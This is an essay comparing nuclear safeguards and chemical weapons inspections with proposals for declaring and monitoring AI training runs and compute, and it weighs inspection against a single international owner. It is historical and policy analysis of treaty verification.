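Nuclear energy and chemicals also have peaceful and military uses. Governments could inspect the many operators in these industries or give the dangerous work to a single owner. The first detailed American plan for nuclear energy proposed a single owner, but governments eventually settled for inspection. They chose inspection for chemicals too.

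### Why American advisers rejected inspection in 1946

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how to control atomic energy internationally. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that a treaty outlawing atomic bombs, with inspectors to check compliance, offered no prospect of security. This was the plan most people had in mind. Historians call the report the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Acheson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

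The first difficulty Barnard and colleagues saw with inspection was that making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve much the same work, so an inspector has to judge what the owner intends. They cite an estimate that one nationally run diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium bombs need, would require 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, keep track of scientists, and see industrial secrets. Few good engineers would want such dreary work, and an agency that only inspected would fall behind the technology. It could not look for a factory that used a principle it didn't know about. Above all, rival countries would suspect each other of cheating, which would give each of them a reason to cheat.

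The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still run research reactors and some power reactors under licence, using fuel that was hard to turn into a bomb. Barnard and colleagues expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants, leaving the rest open to competition.

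The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed keeping inspection but giving an international Authority a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, including uranium mining, partly because this would make inspection easier. If anyone may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to establish where the ore goes, whereas if only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation.

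The Acheson-Lilienthal Report is the best historical support for the critics of compute monitoring, because a group that set out to design an inspection system ended up proposing a single developer. But the group was trying to rule out a surprise attack with atomic bombs, and a government that only wants to know about large training runs can accept far more uncertainty. The group also wanted to centralise only what security required. The proposed Atomic Development Authority would control development centrally, but its plants would be spread among many countries so that a government that seized those on its own territory would gain no advantage over the others.

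### How the Baruch Plan changed the proposal

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, keeps the Authority but allows it "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, so it would not have to own everything. Its control over mines could vary with local conditions.

Baruch's more important change was to call for fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Any of the five great powers could veto such a penalty under the UN Charter, so he wanted them to give up the veto in this field. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

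Neither side gave way in the next six months. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme, the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. It abstained in the vote on 31 December, objecting that the proposal did not ban the bomb. The United States was demobilising its conventional forces while Soviet troops seemed to threaten eastern Europe, and it would not give up its bombs without adequate controls. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a University of Maryland archive collection on the Soviet response, adds that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

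The plan failed over the veto, the order of disarmament and mutual distrust, so nobody found out whether international ownership would have worked better than inspection. A single international AI project would have to settle similar questions about who could block a decision and who would have to stop first.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, uses the approach that the consultants had rejected. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA does not own the material or run the plants.

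A country first declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility, and inspectors compare the design with the building. The operator then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does. At each stocktaking,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and has 518 kg left. Two kilograms are missing, perhaps because of measurement errors, residue in the pipes or theft. Inspectors weigh containers and take samples to find out which explanation is likely.

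The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material to make a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The method is least reliable at the largest plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements were off by 1 per cent, the error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

For this reason, inspectors don't rely on accounts alone. They put seals on containers and cameras in storerooms so they can tell whether anyone has moved the material since their last visit. If a seal is broken, they measure again. How often they visit depends on how quickly someone could use the material in a weapon. In a report on Iran, IAEA (2025) gives one month as its goal for detecting the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

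By 2024, 137 countries had accepted both full safeguards and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to look for undeclared activity. According to a table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material in 75 of these countries had stayed in peaceful use. For another 61, almost half of the total, it could conclude this only about declared material, because even with the wider access it had not finished checking for undeclared activity. Similarly, it is harder to prove that a developer carried out no unreported training runs than to check one it reported.

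The IAEA also depends on governments to let its inspectors in. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran stopped most inspections. In February 2026 it told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). By June 2026, inspectors could work only at the Bushehr power plant. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the UK government told the agency's board that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. At the 60 per cent enrichment the agency last reported, this would contain about ten significant quantities.

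The International Atomic Energy Agency could report that it had lost track of Iran's uranium, but it could not force Iran to show it. An international inspectorate for AI would probably have the same weakness. That may give some reassurance to critics who fear such a body, although the governments that receive its reports may be able to use military force.

### Who runs nuclear plants under inspection

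More than fifty years of inspection have not brought nuclear reactors under one organisation's control. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency could draw conclusions for 175 of the 190 countries covered. About thirty countries have nuclear power stations. Private companies own most of the American ones, while a state-owned company runs the French ones.

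Other parts of the nuclear industry look more concentrated. The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They accept safeguards voluntarily, and JAEA's table covers only ten selected facilities across all five, so inspection falls mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. Only about a dozen countries enrich uranium. If AI followed this pattern, many countries would run models but few would train the most capable ones.

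Inspection is probably not the main cause of this pattern. The five states had all tested nuclear weapons before the treaty existed, and the treaty itself prohibits its other members from acquiring them. Exporting countries restrict sales of enrichment equipment, and enrichment plants are so expensive that a country with a few reactors is usually better off buying its fuel. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium under full safeguards, so inspection does not rule out enrichment. Inspection may even have helped reactors spread, because exporters are more willing to sell them to countries that accept inspectors.

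India, Pakistan and Israel are the closest examples of inspection without a prohibition. They never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but inspectors check particular facilities in each. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them. This suggests that the treaty's ban and export controls restrict weapons programmes more than inspection does. But these countries may have stayed out of the treaty because they wanted weapons, so they are not a fair sample. Exporters also use inspectors' findings when deciding whom to supply, so the effects of inspection and export controls cannot be completely separated.

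### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to make or keep chemical weapons, but private companies still make chemicals that could be useful for them. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a paper by the organisation that carries out the inspections, describes three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses. Schedule 3 chemicals have significant legitimate uses, and factories produce them in large commercial quantities. Member states must also declare many plants that make ordinary organic chemicals.

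By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industrial inspections in more than 80 countries, an average of about 170 a year. It planned 200 for 2025, down from 241 annually before the pandemic.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) says that British officials contact about 350 organisations a year. Companies that expect to make or use scheduled chemicals above certain amounts must report this before the year begins, much as an AI developer might announce a training run. A plant that makes ordinary organic chemicals is subject to the checks only if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

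Britain requires a licence to make or use only the most dangerous chemicals, those in Schedule 1. In 2025 the government issued individual licences to 11 organisations, two of which could produce these chemicals. For almost three decades, Britain has combined this licensing with reporting for other chemicals. This is some evidence that reporting need not lead to licensing, although a government under more pressure might have behaved differently.

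No study seems to isolate the effect of inspections on the structure of the chemical industry, but the British figures allow a rough check. The last column of the table shows the total number of yearly declarations from organisations in each category divided by the number of inspections.

| Category | Organisations declaring in 1997 | Organisations declaring in 2025 | Inspections, 1997–2025 | Average years between inspections |
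|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 9 | 9 | 48 | 7 |
| Schedule 3 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 26 |
| Ordinary organic chemicals | 132 | 66 | 93 | 33 |

The number of organisations declaring ordinary organic chemicals has halved, but this gives the critics little evidence that inspections drove companies out. If they had, the fall should have been greatest in Schedule 2, where inspectors came most often. The number there rose to 19 in 2013 before returning to 9. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero does not explain the changes. Possible causes include energy prices, foreign competition, mergers and companies reducing production below the threshold. The figures do not rule out an effect from paperwork.

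Inspectors have had more trouble with governments than with companies. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. By January 2016 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of everything it had declared, but they could never confirm that the declaration was complete. They also documented many later uses of chemical weapons, some by the Syrian armed forces.

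Any OPCW member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection there, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it. This rule is formally much stronger than the MIRI draft's, which requires both American and Chinese consent, but no country has requested a challenge inspection in 28 years. Governments may have had too little evidence, or may have thought an accusation would do them too much harm.

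### How far the comparison holds for AI

Chips are more like chemicals than enriched uranium because most of their uses are harmless. Chemical inspectors therefore use thresholds and visit most plants very rarely. That may be good enough for chemical weapons, since an army would need tons of them and would have to store them. But a developer could finish a large training run in 90 days, long before the next visit if inspectors came once every seven years. Monthly checks, as for highly enriched uranium, would give inspectors a reasonable chance of noticing the run while it was under way.

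They would have nothing to weigh. A chip is much the same after a training run as before it, and at two bytes per parameter a model of 400 billion parameters takes up only 800 gigabytes, so someone could copy it to a few drives. Verifiers could still keep accounts of chip time:

unaccounted chip-hours = chips × hours − declared use − verified idle time.

If 1 per cent of the computing time of 100,000 H100s were missing over 90 days, the missing time would equal 1,000 chips running for the whole period. On Heim and colleagues' assumptions, those chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the European threshold but above the level at which the MIRI draft bans training.

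Nuclear inspectors who discover that uranium is missing can keep looking for it, because it still exists. But inspecting a chip today may reveal nothing about what it was doing last month if nobody recorded it at the time. AI inspectors would therefore have to rely on continuous records for much of what nuclear inspectors learn by weighing and sampling material.

Barnard and colleagues also relied on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. They thought control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could be produced from clay or iron. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for AI, but the number of chips that would cause concern, the equivalent of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, shrinks as algorithms improve. Nuclear inspectors have never had this problem.

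The consultants worried about trade secrets in 1946, yet nuclear and chemical companies have operated under inspection for decades. AI developers have more reason to worry, because someone who steals a model's parameters has the finished product, while someone who learns how a chemical plant works must still build one.

### An agreement only to declare and monitor

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and foreign policy, considers a milder treaty than the plans for a ban or a single project. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute and let verifiers monitor it. The treaty would not limit what either country trained, but each would get warning of what the other was doing and so have less to fear from surprise.

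Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep records that they could not alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run technical office would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with lists of chips. If the records and lists did not match, the office could ask for access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

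Such a treaty gives verifiers part of the advantage that the consultants sought in 1946. An undeclared run above the threshold would be a violation whatever its purpose, so verifiers would not have to judge the developer's intent. But large clusters would still be legal, whereas the 1946 plan would have banned private uranium mines. Verifiers would therefore have to establish whether a cluster that supposedly served users was secretly training a model. A monopoly would make this easier, which is an argument for one, but it doesn't show that monitoring is impossible without one.

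The harder problem is that the same data centre may serve customers, scientists, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A War on the Rocks article compares it to a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Even a bare series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. An adversary could combine the reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, and could also store them to analyse later with better AI. The article therefore proposes giving verifiers only the evidence of compliance, in a form that lets the inspected country check what they collected and kept. It acknowledges that whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile government is still conjecture.

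Better verification may make an agreement harder to accept, because more detailed records give each side more assurance but also reveal more secrets. Less detailed records leave doubts, which domestic opponents can use to demand more checks. A mild reporting treaty could therefore become much more intrusive without anyone planning it.

The treaty also depends on what each government expects from the race. If the leading government thinks a small lead would soon become permanent, it has little reason to warn its rival. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough equality and knew that each could destroy the other. AI may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

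Governments that cannot get enough assurance can also narrow a treaty to what they can verify, rather than adopt harsher inspection or a single owner. In 1963, instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year to check a test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. For AI, governments could similarly raise the compute threshold until verifiers could reliably check it, which would leave more developers outside the treaty.
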